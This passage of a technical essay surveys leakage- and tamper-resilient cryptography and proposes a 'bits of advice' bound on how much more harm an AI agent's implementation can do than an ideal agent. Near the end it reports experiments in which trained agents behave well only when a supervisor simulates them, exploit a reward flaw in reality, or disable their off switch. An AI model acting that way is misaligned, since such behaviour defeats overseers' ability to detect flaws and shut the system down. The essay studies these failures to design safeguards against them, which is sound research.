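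1. It generates 81,920 dummy traces from the average distribution, without using the real key.
2. It sends them to a leakage function that does know the key. The function goes through the dummies in order. It accepts each one with a probability of 1/1,024 times the ratio between the trace's likelihood with this key and its average likelihood.
3. The function leaks only the number of the first accepted dummy, which fits into 17 bits.
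4. The simulator outputs that dummy.

The accepted dummy has the right distribution, and the chance that the function accepts none is below 2⁻⁸⁰. A scheme that tolerates 17 bits of leakage therefore also tolerates these traces, even if each is several megabytes long. The simulation may take an enormous amount of computation, but Brian and colleagues could still apply the result to many schemes, including some that are secure only against adversaries with limited computing power.

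The result needs a key whose possible values are all about equally likely. It also fails for leakage that is merely close to uninformative in statistical distance. For example, if a device reveals the whole key 1% of the time and nothing otherwise, its leakage is close to uninformative by this measure, but nobody can imitate that leakage well without almost the whole key. Duc and colleagues avoid this problem because in their model each wire leaks separately, with independent noise.

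The objection about trace length is therefore weaker than it first seemed. But the engineer still has to show that the traces lower the min-entropy by no more than 10 bits, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to do that.

### An assumption that a laboratory could refute

Standaert, Olivier Pereira and Yu Yu tried in 2013 to find an assumption that engineers could test directly. They assumed that somebody who owns a copy of the device but doesn't know the secret key can produce traces that look like the real ones. They called this simulatable leakage, and it let them avoid describing the leakage function mathematically. If the assumption holds, a proof can replace the real traces with simulated ones. This was enough to prove the security of a natural key-updating generator without unusual design changes.

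Their first simulator made a trace for a given plaintext and ciphertext by joining two halves. The first half came from encrypting the real plaintext under a random key, and the second from an encryption under the same key that ended in the real ciphertext. The beginning and end of the simulated trace therefore matched the data that the adversary could see.

In 2014, Longo Galea and colleagues found that they could detect the simulated traces from the correlation between successive samples. Standaert and colleagues replied that the test mostly picked up correlated noise, not anything about the secret. The finding contradicted the proof's assumption that real and simulated traces are indistinguishable, but it didn't give an attacker the key. Both groups thought better simulators were worth looking for. Standaert still considered the indistinguishability assumption the only one for quantitative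 proofs that one can physically verify or falsify.

I think that is a good argument for the paradigm, though not for the simulator.

 The quick refutation does show that the assumption was testable, whereas nobody knew how to check a claim about a chip's pseudoentropy.

### Shares that don't leak separately

Masking, the engineers' name for computing on shares, works only if the shares leak independently. Standaert pointed out in 2011 that they don't at the level of gates.

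One cause is timing. On paper, a wire carries one value per clock cycle. On a chip, signals reach a gate at slightly different times, so its output may flip several times before it settles. Engineers call these flips glitches, and every flip draws current. With two shares, the AND gate of Ishai and colleagues uses one random bit *z*, and its second output share is

$$c_2 = a_2b_2 \oplus (z \oplus a_1b_2) \oplus a_2b_1$$

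The settled value reveals nothing, because *z* masks it. But suppose *z* and *a*₂*b*₁ arrive late, and their wires still carry 0. Then the output wire briefly carries

$$a_2b_2 \oplus a_1b_2 = a \text{ AND } b_2$$

which can be 1 only if the secret bit *a* is 1.

Coupling between neighbouring wires has a similar effect. If two shares *x*₁ and *x*₂ leak separately, the power is something like α₁*x*₁ + α₂*x*₂, and its average is the same for both values of the secret. Coupling adds a term β*x*₁*x*₂, which averages β/2 when the secret is 0, because the shares are 00 or 11, but is always zero when the secret is 1, because the shares are 01 or 10. An attacker can then learn the secret by averaging power measurements, which using two shares was supposed to prevent.

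Designers responded to glitches with threshold implementations, which divide each operation into parts. Every part lacks at least one share, so no glitch within it can combine all the shares. Standaert notes that this closely resembles the divided memory that Dziembowski and Pietrzak had introduced in their cipher for theoretical reasons. In 2018, Sebastian Faust and colleagues changed the probing model itself. In their "robust" version, a needle on a gate's output reads every stable signal that feeds into the gate, and the model can also let a needle read adjacent wires. The old kind of proof works again in this model, but circuits have to meet a stricter condition.

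Micali and Reyzin's axiom that only computation leaks is inexact too. According to Standaert, it is formally incorrect for chips with features smaller than 65 nanometres, because they leak stored data even when they are not computing on it. In 2011 this static leakage was still orders of magnitude smaller than the leakage from computation.

### Hertzbleed and GoFetch

Programmers had responded to Kocher's timing attack with constant-time code, which runs the same instructions and accesses the same memory addresses whatever the secret is. This code relies on its own leakage model, in which an attacker learns the instructions and addresses but not the data.

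In 2022, Yingchen Wang and colleagues described Hertzbleed, an attack on constant-time code. Modern processors lower their clock frequency when they draw too much power, and the power they draw depends on the data they process. Two runs with the same number of clock cycles can therefore take different amounts of time. Wang and colleagues used this difference to recover keys remotely from constant-time implementations of SIKE, a public-key scheme. Programmers had assumed that a fixed number of cycles means a fixed running time, which let them treat power analysis as a danger only when an attacker had physical access to the machine.

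Repairing the model requires letting timing depend on power, which means that code whose timing can be measured remotely also needs protection against power analysis. AMD recommended masking, hiding or regular key changes. The developers of the affected SIKE libraries made a much narrower repair, adding a check that rejects the inputs the attack relied on.

GoFetch, which Boru Chen and colleagues published in 2024, concerns the prefetcher in Apple's M-series processors, a component that tries to load data before a program needs them. This prefetcher also reads the contents of memory, and if a value resembles an address, it may load whatever is stored there. Other programs can detect the resulting change in the cache. Constant-time code never uses a secret as an address, but the prefetcher may treat one as an address anyway. Chen and colleagues extracted keys from constant-time implementations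 of four cryptographic schemes.

These chips broke the assumption that data values stay hidden as long as the program's own addresses don't depend on them. A correct model for these chips has to either include some values in the leakage or require that the prefetcher be off. A processor setting turns the prefetcher off for sensitive code on the M3, but not on the M1 and M2, where programmers have to use other protections, such as blinding. Whether a program is secure therefore depends on the processor, as Micali and Reyzin's second axiom suggests.

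### How close the bounds are now

The bounds for masking have improved a good deal since 2014. Masure (2025), in *A Decade of Masking Security Proofs*, gives a current one for the scheme of Ishai and colleagues. With *d* shares and a circuit of |C| gates, the advantage is at most

$$|C| \cdot \big(O(d) \cdot |F| \cdot \delta\big)^d$$

where O(*d*) stands for some constant times *d*. The bound of Duc and colleagues, in the same form, had the exponent *d*/2. When the exponent doubles, a designer needs roughly half as many shares for the same guarantee. Since the cost of an AND gate grows with the square of the number of shares, that would make it about four times cheaper.

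The remaining factors still matter. Masure's typical values are 2 to 16 shares, 10³ to 10⁵ gates, and 256 to 2⁵⁰ possible values per wire. He argues that one can't remove these factors without further assumptions about the circuit. The factors *d* and |C| reflect attacks that combine many leaks from the same run.

A simplified version of his example explains |F|. Suppose a device reveals only whether a byte is zero. A random byte is zero with probability 1/256, so δ is about 0.008, and the device looks noisier than the 51% reading. But if a circuit stores single bits in byte-sized wires, every value is 0 or 1, and the same leak reveals all of them. Measuring the noise on random bytes would not detect this.

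In *From Random Probing to Noisy Leakages Without Field-Size Dependence*, Brian, Dziembowski and Faust (2024) nevertheless obtained a reduction in which the required noise doesn't depend on |F|. In *Bypassing the Random-Probing Model in Masking Security Proofs*, Béguinot, Brian and Masure (2026) still describe dependence on |F| as a general problem of proofs that go through random probing, and say it doesn't reflect the physics of the devices. They work with noisy leakage directly and find that, for the simplest masked circuits, the necessary noise grows with the square root of |F|, whereas the older proofs required it to grow with |F|. When |F| is 2²³, that is a factor of about 2,900 instead of 8.4 million, ignoring constants.

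They also give an example of two masked implementations, one more secure in the random probing model and the other more secure in the more realistic noisy model. A designer who compared the two by their random-probing bounds would choose the one that is less secure in the noisy model.

In *A Formal Security Proof of Masking*, Ueno, Inoue and colleagues (2025) bound the success rate of an attack, a measure evaluators already use. They too avoid random probing, and they checked their claims with numerical evaluations. Such checks can show that a formula is accurate when its assumptions hold, but not that a particular chip satisfies them.

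Industry mostly evaluates a product by attacking it. Masure compares this with proving security. Attacking a product shows how secure it is now, but evaluators have to repeat the work whenever attacks improve. A proof covers future attacks within its model, but it may require much more protection than the device needs. The gap between the best known attack and the proven bound has narrowed, though it remains large for circuits with few shares and large fields.

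### What engineers could use

In *Leakage Resilient Circuits*, Faust asked whether provably secure implementations existed and answered "Probably not yet!" He still thought the proofs were useful for finding flaws, suggesting new designs and stating formal requirements for hardware.

The probing model gave engineers a precise specification, the masking order. A circuit is secure at order *t* if no *t* of its wires together reveal anything about the secret. A designer can check this on the circuit diagram, increasingly with software, before anyone makes the chip. If the check fails, the designer knows which wires to repair. The noisy model explains why a higher order helps and how much hardware noise that requires.

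Researchers also ran some of the theoretical encodings on real processors. Faust reports an AES implementation that stored secrets as inner products on an 8-bit microcontroller and took 1.9 million clock cycles with the smallest setting. In his comparison, the implementation's leakage revealed less about the secret than that of ordinary masking with three shares. But Prouff, Rivain and Thomas Roche then found a small bias that an attacker could see at a single point of the leakage trace.

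Standaert and colleagues proposed a more efficient compromise in 2015. A device uses one heavily protected component only to start each session. A less protected cipher handles the rest of the session and keeps changing its key. For authentication, this gives nearly the usual guarantee against forgery. For encryption, the usual guarantee requires the leakage to stop before the adversary sees the ciphertext, which Standaert considers unrealistic. He and his colleagues instead proved that encrypting many blocks is about as secure as encrypting one, and left the security of that one block for engineers to measure.

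## What would a leakage-style definition of an agent say?

A leakage-style definition of an agent would limit how much more harm an implementation can do than the ideal agent. No published theory of agents appears to have an explicit leakage function, so the definition proposed below is new. Unlike the cryptographers' definitions, it has not been through years of attempts to break it.

The closest work is about data security. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that cryptographers can prove protocols secure in formal models, while people who build AI agents have no such models. Developing them would take a formal language for the agent's behaviour, a model of what an adversary can do, and theorems for combining proofs about single components. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) includes an explicit channel. It models an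 agent as a pipeline that selects private data, assembles them, carries out a task and produces something an attacker can observe. It measures how much of the private data the attacker can recover. This is a leakage model in the cryptographers' sense, but it is meant for protecting the agent's data rather than its decisions.

### Translating the parts

Most parts of the cryptographers' model have an obvious counterpart.

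| Leakage-resilient cryptography | Theory of agents |
|---|---|
| Abstract machine | Ideal agent |
| Device that runs it | Implementation |
| Leakage function, with a limit | The implementation's departure from the ideal agent, with a limit |
| Secret | Property to preserve, such as "never gives a fatal dose" |
| Adversary | Environment, or an optimiser that exploits departures |
| Adversary's advantage | Added probability that the property fails |

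Assuming an adversary is useful even though most environments aren't hostile, because a training algorithm that adjusts a system millions of times to raise its score tends to find any departure that raises the score, whether or not anybody intended it. A limit that holds against an adversary also holds against such a search. It holds in environments with no adversary too, although it may be far more pessimistic than necessary. Micali and Reyzin likewise started from the strongest adversary they could.

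The secret is harder to translate. Suppose an AI system controls a hospital's infusion pump. If someone can read the dose from the pump's power consumption, the patient loses some privacy but still gets the right dose. If the implementation doubles the dose, the patient may die, even though nothing leaked. Most theorems of leakage-resilient cryptography are about protecting secrets, while most of AI safety is about preventing harmful actions such as doubling the dose.

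Hiding a value doesn't protect it from change either. For example, the three shares that hide a secret bit from a probing needle might be (0, 1, 0), which encode a 1. If an attacker flips the first share, they become (1, 1, 0), which encode a 0. The attacker has reversed the bit without learning it. If the bit determines whether a robot approaches people or avoids them, the robot will now do the opposite of what it was meant to do.

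### When the attacker changes the device

Cryptographers call such changes tampering. A tampering function changes a device's internal state, whereas a leakage function only reads it. An attacker might tamper with a device by cutting a wire, or by heating a chip until some of its memory changes.

In 1997, Dan Boneh, Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton showed that a single faulty signature can be enough to break RSA. The signer's secret is a pair of primes, and many devices save time by computing the signature separately modulo each prime and then combining the results. If the primes are 3 and 11, the public modulus is 33. The correct signature on the message 2 is 29, which anyone can check because 29³ is 2 modulo 33. If a fault disturbs only the calculation modulo 11, the device might output 8. This signature is wrong, since 8³ is 17 modulo 33, but it is still right modulo 3. The error, 17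 − 2 = 15, is therefore a multiple of 3 but not of 11. The attacker computes the greatest common divisor of 15 and 33, which is the secret prime 3.

The attacker uses the faulty signature only as a clue to the key, but an agent's faulty output could itself be the harm.

In *Algorithmic Tamper-Proof (ATP) Security*, Gennaro, Lysyanskaya and colleagues (2004) proposed a device with a circuit that nobody can change and a memory that the adversary can change with any efficient function. The memory contains the secret and a digital signature on it. The circuit checks the signature before every use and destroys the device if the check fails. The adversary can't sign a different secret, so the device either works with the right one or stops working.

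This comes close to what one would want for an agent, but *Non-Malleable Codes* (Dziembowski, Pietrzak and Wichs, 2010) identifies two problems with it. First, an adversary can set the first bit of the secret to 0 and see whether the device still works, which it does only if the bit was already 0. Some schemes can tolerate losing a few bits this way, but the method doesn't protect every program. Second, the signing key has to stay outside the device, so the device cannot update its own state. This would be a serious restriction for an agent that learns, because its memory has to change.

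The assumption of an untouchable circuit is also a strong one. Without it, the adversary can force the wire that reports the result of the check to read "correct". *Private Circuits II* (Ishai, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2006) nevertheless shows how to protect circuits in which every wire is open to tampering. The untouched circuit works normally, but almost any change triggers a mechanism that erases the memory. This mechanism is itself spread across the circuit with random encodings, so the adversary can't easily disable it. If the adversary can only set wires to 0, it may change any number of them. If it can also set them to 1 or flip them, the construction tolerates a limited number of changes per clock cycle. The changes can be permanent, so over time the adversary may alter every wire.

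Later designs relax these limits. In *Tamper-Proof Circuits* (Faust, Pietrzak and Venturi, 2011), the adversary can try to change every wire at once, as long as each attempt fails with some probability. In *Securing Circuits against Constant-Rate Tampering* (Dachman-Soled and Kalai), the adversary can change a constant fraction of all wires in every run.

None of these circuits guarantees the right answer, and Dachman-Soled and Kalai point out that none could, since the adversary can always change the final output wire. Ishai and colleagues remark that secrecy is the main concern once an adversary has the device, so they count self-destruction as a success. An agent's designer could adopt this standard if stopping is safe, as it usually is for a warehouse robot. It would not suit an autopilot, because erasing its memory in mid-flight would stop it from flying the plane safely.

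An older line of research does aim at correct behaviour. In 1956, John von Neumann considered circuits in which every gate independently makes an error with a small fixed probability. Later researchers showed that any circuit of σ gates can be made reliable using a number of gates proportional to σ log σ, and that some circuits need that many. Errors chosen by an adversary are much harder to tolerate. Dachman-Soled and Kalai describe a construction by Anna Gál and Mario Szegedy that tolerates them for functions that depend only on how many input bits are 1. Their more general construction needs a proof of the correct output to be supplied along with the input, which largely removes the reason to compute that output.

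### Non-malleable codes

If neither a correct result nor reliable detection is possible, one can still ask that the adversary not be able to make a *meaningful* change. Dziembowski and colleagues define this with a simple experiment. A device stores a message *s* as a codeword Enc(*s*), using some randomness. The adversary applies a tampering function *f* from a family *F* of allowed functions. The device then decodes the result:

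$$\text{Tamper}(f, s) = \text{Dec}\big(f(\text{Enc}(s))\big)$$

An error-correcting code would have to return *s* every time. This is impossible if *F* contains the function that sets every bit to 0, because the result contains no information about *s*. An error-detecting code may return either *s* or an error symbol. But if *F* contains a function that overwrites the memory with a valid codeword for some other message, the device cannot detect the change.

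A code is non-malleable if the decoded message is either *s* or unrelated to *s*. Formally, every *f* in *F* must have a distribution *D*_f, independent of *s*, over messages, the error symbol and a special symbol "same". For every *s*, drawing from *D*_f and replacing "same" with *s* must give a distribution statistically close to Tamper(*f*, *s*).

The three shares above fail this test because when *f* flips the first share, the result is always the opposite of *s*, and no distribution that doesn't depend on *s* can produce that. The function that overwrites the memory passes, because *D*_f can return the adversary's message every time.

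This protects a device in a simple way. The device decodes its state, runs the program, and stores the new state in a new encoding. If the outcome of tampering is "same", the device behaves as if nothing had happened. Otherwise it runs on an unrelated state, and the adversary learns nothing because it could have run the program on that state without the device.

If an agent's memory contains its goal, non-malleability would prevent an adversary from turning an unknown goal into its opposite, or from changing one term in it while leaving the rest alone. The adversary could still replace the whole goal with one of its own. Cryptographers accept this because the new goal reveals nothing about the old one, but it could still endanger people near the agent.

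No code is non-malleable against every tampering function. For any code, some function decodes the memory, flips the last bit of the message and encodes the result, which makes the new message closely related to the old one. This function depends on the code, so Dziembowski and colleagues could ask whether every smaller family of functions has some code that is non-malleable against it.

A randomly chosen code will almost certainly resist a whole family *F* of functions if log₂ log₂ |*F*| is sufficiently below *n*, the length of the codeword in bits. There are 2^(*n*·2ⁿ) possible functions on codewords, so for the family of all of them this number is *n* + log₂ *n*, which is too large. For functions that change the left and right halves of the codeword separately, it is *n*/2 + log₂ *n*, which is below *n* by about *n*/2. The theorem needs this gap to exceed about three times the length of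 the message, so the message can be about a sixth as long as the codeword.

A random code is far too large to write down. An attacker can tamper with any code by decoding the message, flipping a bit and encoding the result. If the code is efficient, this attack is efficient too, so no efficient code can resist all efficient tampering functions. Dziembowski and colleagues give an efficient code for functions that treat each bit separately, by keeping it, flipping it or setting it to 0 or 1. They thought these functions covered most of the tampering attacks that people had demonstrated in practice.

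A limit on the length of the leaked output works whatever function the adversary picks, but for tampering the designer has to specify which functions are allowed. This may be why Wichs found it much harder to come up with general models of tampering than of leakage.

### Limiting what the tamperer knows

A limit in bits also works for tampering in one case. An algebraic manipulation detection code protects a stored message against an adversary who can add any amount to the codeword but can't see it. Aggarwal, Kazana and Obremski (2025), in *Leakage-resilient Algebraic Manipulation Detection Codes with Optimal Parameters*, study adversaries who can see part of the codeword.

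In a simple version of their code, the device stores the message *m*, a random number *x* and a check value, all in a finite field with *q* elements:

$$\big(m,\ x,\ x^3 + mx\big)$$

An adversary that knew *x* could add α to the message and α*x* to the check value, and the altered codeword would still pass the check. Without knowing *x*, the adversary can pass the check only if *x* happens to solve an equation of degree at most 2, which is determined by the additions it chose. The equation has at most two solutions, so the adversary succeeds with probability at most 2/*q*, which is 2⁻¹²⁷ when *q* = 2¹²⁸.

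Now suppose the adversary first learns λ bits about the codeword. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that its chance of success grows by a factor of at most 2^λ. After 40 bits of leakage, it is at most 2⁻⁸⁷. The proof has the same form as the guessing lemma for secret keys, but the conclusion is about the device accepting a false message. **So the factor 2^λ can limit wrong behaviour as well as lost secrets.**

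### A candidate definition

In Dachman-Soled and Kalai's theorem, the tampered circuit may reveal slightly more than a sealed box would. If an adversary runs the circuit up to *T* times, a simulator given the ordinary inputs and outputs, plus log₂ *T* bits of leakage about the secret, can reproduce what the adversary sees. For a million runs, the leakage is about 20 bits. The theorem therefore measures the difference between the real device and the ideal one by the number of extra bits the simulator needs.

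A definition for agents can also use extra bits, but they should go into the ideal agent, as advice from an adversary. A cryptographic device harms its owner by giving bits to the adversary, whereas an agent can do harm because something in the world, or in its own training, has steered its choices. Cryptographers already have adversaries that use advice, such as the one in Chung's *Thinking Inside the Box* (2024), which plants a backdoor and uses unlimited computing power to prepare an advice string of limited length for later use.

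The candidate definition is this: **an implementation is within λ bits of an ideal agent if, whatever harm the implementation does, the ideal agent could do with at least the same probability given λ bits of adversarial advice.** More precisely, let *I* be the implementation, *A* the ideal agent and *H* a harmful event. For every environment in some stated class and every *H*, there must be an adviser *g* such that

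$$\Pr[I \text{ causes } H] \le \Pr[A \text{ with } \lambda \text{ bits from } g \text{ causes } H]$$

The adviser may know everything about the environment and the event, and may choose the bits of advice one at a time as events unfold. The definition uses the advice only as a measure. The implementation need not contain any advice or anything resembling an adviser, just as a simulator in cryptography need not resemble a real attacker.

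The argument behind the guessing lemma turns this into a bound. Let *p* be the probability that the ideal agent causes *H* when λ coin tosses replace the adviser's bits. The coins match those bits with probability 1/2^λ, whatever the adviser knows, so

$$\Pr[I \text{ causes } H] \le 2^{\lambda}\, p$$

If *p* is 10⁻⁶ and λ is 10, the implementation causes the harm with probability at most 1,024 × 10⁻⁶, or about 10⁻³. If λ is 20, the bound is about 1.05, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. A designer who can accept a probability of 10⁻⁴ can allow six bits, since the bound is 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ at six bits and 1.28 × 10⁻⁴ at seven.

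The bound can't be improved without further assumptions. Suppose a warehouse robot tosses 20 coins to choose among 1,048,576 routes, one of which knocks over a shelf. Normally the robot takes that route about once in a million trips. An adviser who controls ten of the coins can set them to the values that route requires, which raises the rate to once in 1,024 trips, and an adviser who controls all 20 can make the robot take it every time.

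### What the advice replaces

The bound is useful only if *p* is small, and *p* depends on how the ideal agent uses its advice. Suppose the agent treats the first bit as an order, with 1 meaning "open the valve". Random advice then opens the valve half the time, so *p* is 1/2 and the bound is worthless. If the agent instead ignores its advice, the implementation has to be at least as safe as the ideal agent for every event, however large λ is.

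Judging by the robot example, a better rule is to let the advice replace some of the agent's own coin tosses. Random advice then leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged, and *p* is the ordinary probability that the ideal agent causes the harm.

This requires an agent that tosses coins. AIXI always takes an action with the highest expected reward, and if it has no ties to break, it makes no random choices. If such an agent never takes some action in a given situation, *p* is zero and so is 2^λ·*p*. An implementation that takes the action even once in a trillion times then fails the definition for every λ. One could start from a randomized ideal agent, or allow a small extra term δ:

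$$\Pr[I \text{ causes } H] \le 2^{\lambda}\, p + \delta$$

Differential privacy, a standard way of protecting individuals in published statistics, uses an inequality of this form. The δ would cover events such as a cosmic ray hitting the memory, but it has to be smaller than the harm one is willing to accept, because a larger δ would hide unacceptable harm.

Long-running agents raise another difficulty if the adviser gets one bit per decision instead of λ bits in total. Suppose a harm takes 20 particular decisions in a row, each of which the ideal agent makes half the time. The harm normally happens about once in a million attempts, but one bit of advice per decision makes it certain. Cryptographers deal with continual leakage by re-encoding the secret, which makes earlier leaks useless. An agent has no obvious equivalent, because re-encoding can't undo an action. If every harm needed only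 one bad decision, and the advice on earlier decisions couldn't make a later one more dangerous, the total risk would be at most 2^λ times the sum of the separate risks. That bound doesn't cover harms that take many steps, which a patient adviser would look for.

The definition is also relative, like leakage tolerance. If the ideal agent causes some harm half the time, an implementation within zero bits of it may do so too. The theorem would then be true but useless, because the ideal agent is itself harmful.

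### Quantilizers obey the same inequality

In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed a kind of agent that satisfies this inequality by design. She was concerned with agents that maximize a slightly wrong utility function. The highest-scoring action may be excellent, or it may be a disaster that the function scores too highly.

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a human might take in the same situation. It ranks the actions by utility and picks at random, according to the base distribution, from the best fraction *q*. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely actions, and the one with the highest utility is a disaster. A human who picks at random causes the disaster 0.1% of the time, and a maximizer causes it every time. A quantilizer with *q* = 1% picks from the best ten actions, so it causes the disaster 10% of the time.

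In general, an action in the top fraction becomes 1/*q* times as likely as before, and the others become impossible (an action on the borderline is somewhere in between). If the base distribution causes a harm with probability *p*, then

$$\Pr[\text{quantilizer causes } H] \le \frac{p}{q}$$

This is the bound above with *q* = 2^(−λ). A quantilizer that picks from the best 1/1,024 of actions is like a base agent with ten bits of advice. As *q* goes to zero, the quantilizer becomes a maximizer and the guarantee disappears. Taylor also proved that if one knows only the average harm under the base distribution, no other method gets more expected utility with the same worst-case guarantee.

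A similar bound applies to best-of-*n* sampling, a widely used method in which a language model writes *n* answers and a scoring program picks one. Picking one of 1,024 answers takes ten bits. If a single answer is harmful with probability 10⁻⁶, the chance that any of the 1,024 is harmful is at most about 10⁻³, so the chance that the program picks a harmful answer is no higher than that, however bad the program is.

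Taylor's agent satisfies the inequality because Taylor designed the selection rule and could choose *q*. But for an implementation produced by training, someone would have to find out what λ is.

### Why the measure matters

Developers who want to keep a trained model close to an earlier one usually limit the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two. In bits, the divergence of the implementation *I* from the ideal agent *A* is

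$$D(I \,\|\, A) = \sum_x I(x) \log_2 \frac{I(x)}{A(x)}$$

where *x* runs over everything the agent might do. This is the *average* of the log of the ratio between the two probabilities, whereas the candidate definition limits the ratio for every event.

The divergence can be small even when λ has to be large. Suppose the ideal agent causes a disaster with probability 10⁻⁹ and the implementation causes it with probability 10⁻², while the relative probabilities of all other outcomes stay the same. The disaster is ten million times as likely under the implementation, so it contributes 0.01 × log₂ 10⁷, or about 0.233 bits, to the divergence. The other outcomes are slightly less likely, which subtracts about 0.014 bits. The divergence is therefore only about 0.22 bits, although λ would have to be more than 23. Mutual information can be a misleading measure of key leakage for the same reason.

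Making the ideal agent safer helps very little under a KL limit. To be sure that an implementation with a divergence of 0.22 bits causes the disaster at most once in a thousand times, the ideal agent would have to cause it with a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁹.

The chi-squared divergence lies between the two. It is the average, under the ideal agent, of the squared difference between the ratio and 1:

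$$\chi^2(I \,\|\, A) = \sum_x A(x)\left(\frac{I(x)}{A(x)} - 1\right)^2$$

In the example it is about 100,000, so it does reflect the disaster. If no ratio is greater than 2, the chi-squared divergence is at most 1, which in turn means the KL divergence is at most 1 bit. Neither implication holds in reverse, and the table shows how much worse things can get under each limit.

| Limit on the implementation | Largest possible harm if *p* = 10⁻⁶ | Largest possible harm if *p* = 10⁻¹² |
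|---|---|---|
| No event more than twice as likely (λ = 1) | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| Chi-squared divergence at most 1 | About 10⁻³ | About 10⁻⁶ |
| KL divergence at most 1 bit | About 6.8% | About 3.0% |

If the ideal agent becomes a million times safer, the implementation becomes a million times safer under the first limit and a thousand times safer under the second, because the second depends on the square root of *p*. Under the third, the risk falls by only a little more than half.

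### Rewards with heavy tails

In 2024, Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso showed how this could undermine a common way of training language models. Developers first train a reward model to predict how highly people would rate an answer. They then train the language model to get high predicted ratings, with a penalty for KL divergence from the original model. The predicted rating is the answer's true value plus an error. Kwa and colleagues studied the case where this error has a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are rare but not exponentially rare.

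Suppose the error exceeds *t* with probability 1/*t*² under the original model. An error above a million then has probability 10⁻¹². If a new model produces such an error once in a thousand answers, its average reward rises by about 1,000 and its divergence is about 0.03 bits. If it instead produces an error above 10¹² once in a million answers, its average reward rises by about a million and the divergence falls to about 0.00006 bits. So the gain can grow without limit while the penalty approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues proved that this is possible for any heavy-tailed error, and that the resulting models may be no more useful than the original.

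This doesn't work if the tail is light. When the chance of an error above *t* is 2^(−*t*), each additional unit of average error requires about one more bit of divergence. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, optimizing harder under a KL penalty produces more useful models. They also examined some open reward models and found their tails consistent with light-tailed error, so their theorem about heavy tails describes a possible failure that they had not observed.

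If the ratio is limited, the average error size can grow by at most a factor of 2^λ. In the example, the average is 2 under the original model, so with λ = 1 it cannot exceed 4, however heavy the tail is.

Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan studied chi-squared limits. They assume that the reward used in training, the proxy, has some correlation *r* with the true reward under a reference policy. Measure the improvement of the new policy over the reference policy in standard deviations, and write *G* for its improvement in true reward and *G*′ for its improvement in the proxy. Then

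$$G \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(G' - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

This is because the proxy is the sum of a part proportional to the true reward and an error uncorrelated with it, and the chi-squared divergence limits how much of the improvement can come from the error. With *r* = 0.8 and a divergence of 1, the error can account for at most 0.6 standard deviations. If the proxy improved by 0.9, then the true reward improved by at least 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38. If the proxy improved by only 0.5, the true reward is not guaranteed to have improved.

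Laidlaw and colleagues apply the divergence to how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there, not just to its choice of action in a given situation. A slight change in steering can take a car to quite different places. In their experiments, which included simulated traffic control, penalizing this divergence prevented reward hacking (a rising proxy with a falling true reward) better than the usual KL penalty on actions. But their bound requires the proxy to have a finite standard deviation, and an error with the tail 1/*t*² doesn't have one, so even a chi-squared limit would not contain it.

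The limit on ratios gives the strongest guarantee and is the hardest to check. One can estimate KL divergence from samples if both systems' output probabilities are available, but the largest ratio may belong to an event that never occurs in the samples. Suppose the ideal agent causes some harm with probability 10⁻⁹ and a developer claims λ is 10. The implementation should then cause that harm with probability at most about 10⁻⁶. To confirm this with 95% confidence by testing alone, the developer would need about three million independent runs without the harm, and those runs would cover only the harms the testers had thought to look for.

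## Which parts of embeddedness can be modelled as leakage or tampering?

The tampering model fits an agent whose channels are unreliable or whose parts break. It fits an agent that is much smaller than its world only under a condition that real agents don't meet. It doesn't fit self-reference, because it requires comparing an implementation with an ideal agent, and agent theorists haven't settled what the ideal agent would do in that case.

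### When the world carries out a different action

Most work on reinforcement learning uses a Markov decision process. The world is in some state *s*, the agent's policy π picks action *a* with probability π(*a* | *s*), and the world returns a reward and moves to a new state. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, add a function

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

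which is the probability that the world carries out *a* when the policy is π. In the ordinary process it equals π(*a* | *s*). In a modified-action process it can be anything, so it can describe a worn motor, a supervisor's override, or the errors that engineers introduce when they compress a policy to fit a small chip. It takes the whole policy as input, so it can even describe a supervisor who inspects the agent's neural network before letting it act.

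A simple safety constraint is a tampering function on the agent's output. It forbids certain actions and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to 1. The size of such tampering can sometimes be measured in bits. If the policy chose permitted actions half the time, the constraint makes each of them twice as likely, which counts as one bit of advice at that step.

Langlois and Everitt don't limit *P*_A, however, but study how learning algorithms respond to it. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table with an estimate of the total reward that follows each action in each state. After every step it updates the entry for the action that actually happened, assuming that the best action will come next. An override therefore only provides data about the replacement action. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best if there were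 no modifications, provided every action happens in every state infinitely often.

Evolution strategies instead try out whole policies and keep the ones that get more reward, so they also find ways around the modification. A third algorithm, Sarsa, resembles Q-learning but bases its estimates on the next action instead of the best one. "Virtual" Sarsa uses the next action the policy chose and ignores modifications. "Empirical" Sarsa uses the next action the world carried out, so it accounts for modifications in later states but not in the current one.

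Langlois and Everitt tested this in a small environment with a flaw in its reward. The agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one, and 10% of the time it gets the other one. Completing the task honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in simulation, the supervisor aborts the real task, which costs the agent 3. All 100 training runs gave the same policies, and the last column follows from the rewards:

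| Algorithm | Task chosen | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Exploits | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

An honest agent would average a reward of 1.8. Evolution strategies do better by producing a policy that behaves well only when the supervisor simulates it. Langlois and Everitt think Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

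Ignoring modifications isn't always safe, though. In another test, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions were random. Q-learning drank the whisky and left its off switch alone, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky and disabled the switch. A designer can get an agent that avoids the whisky and leaves the switch alone by treating the whisky's effect as a fact about the world and the off switch as a modification. This requires the whisky's effect to depend only on the current state and what the policy would do in it.

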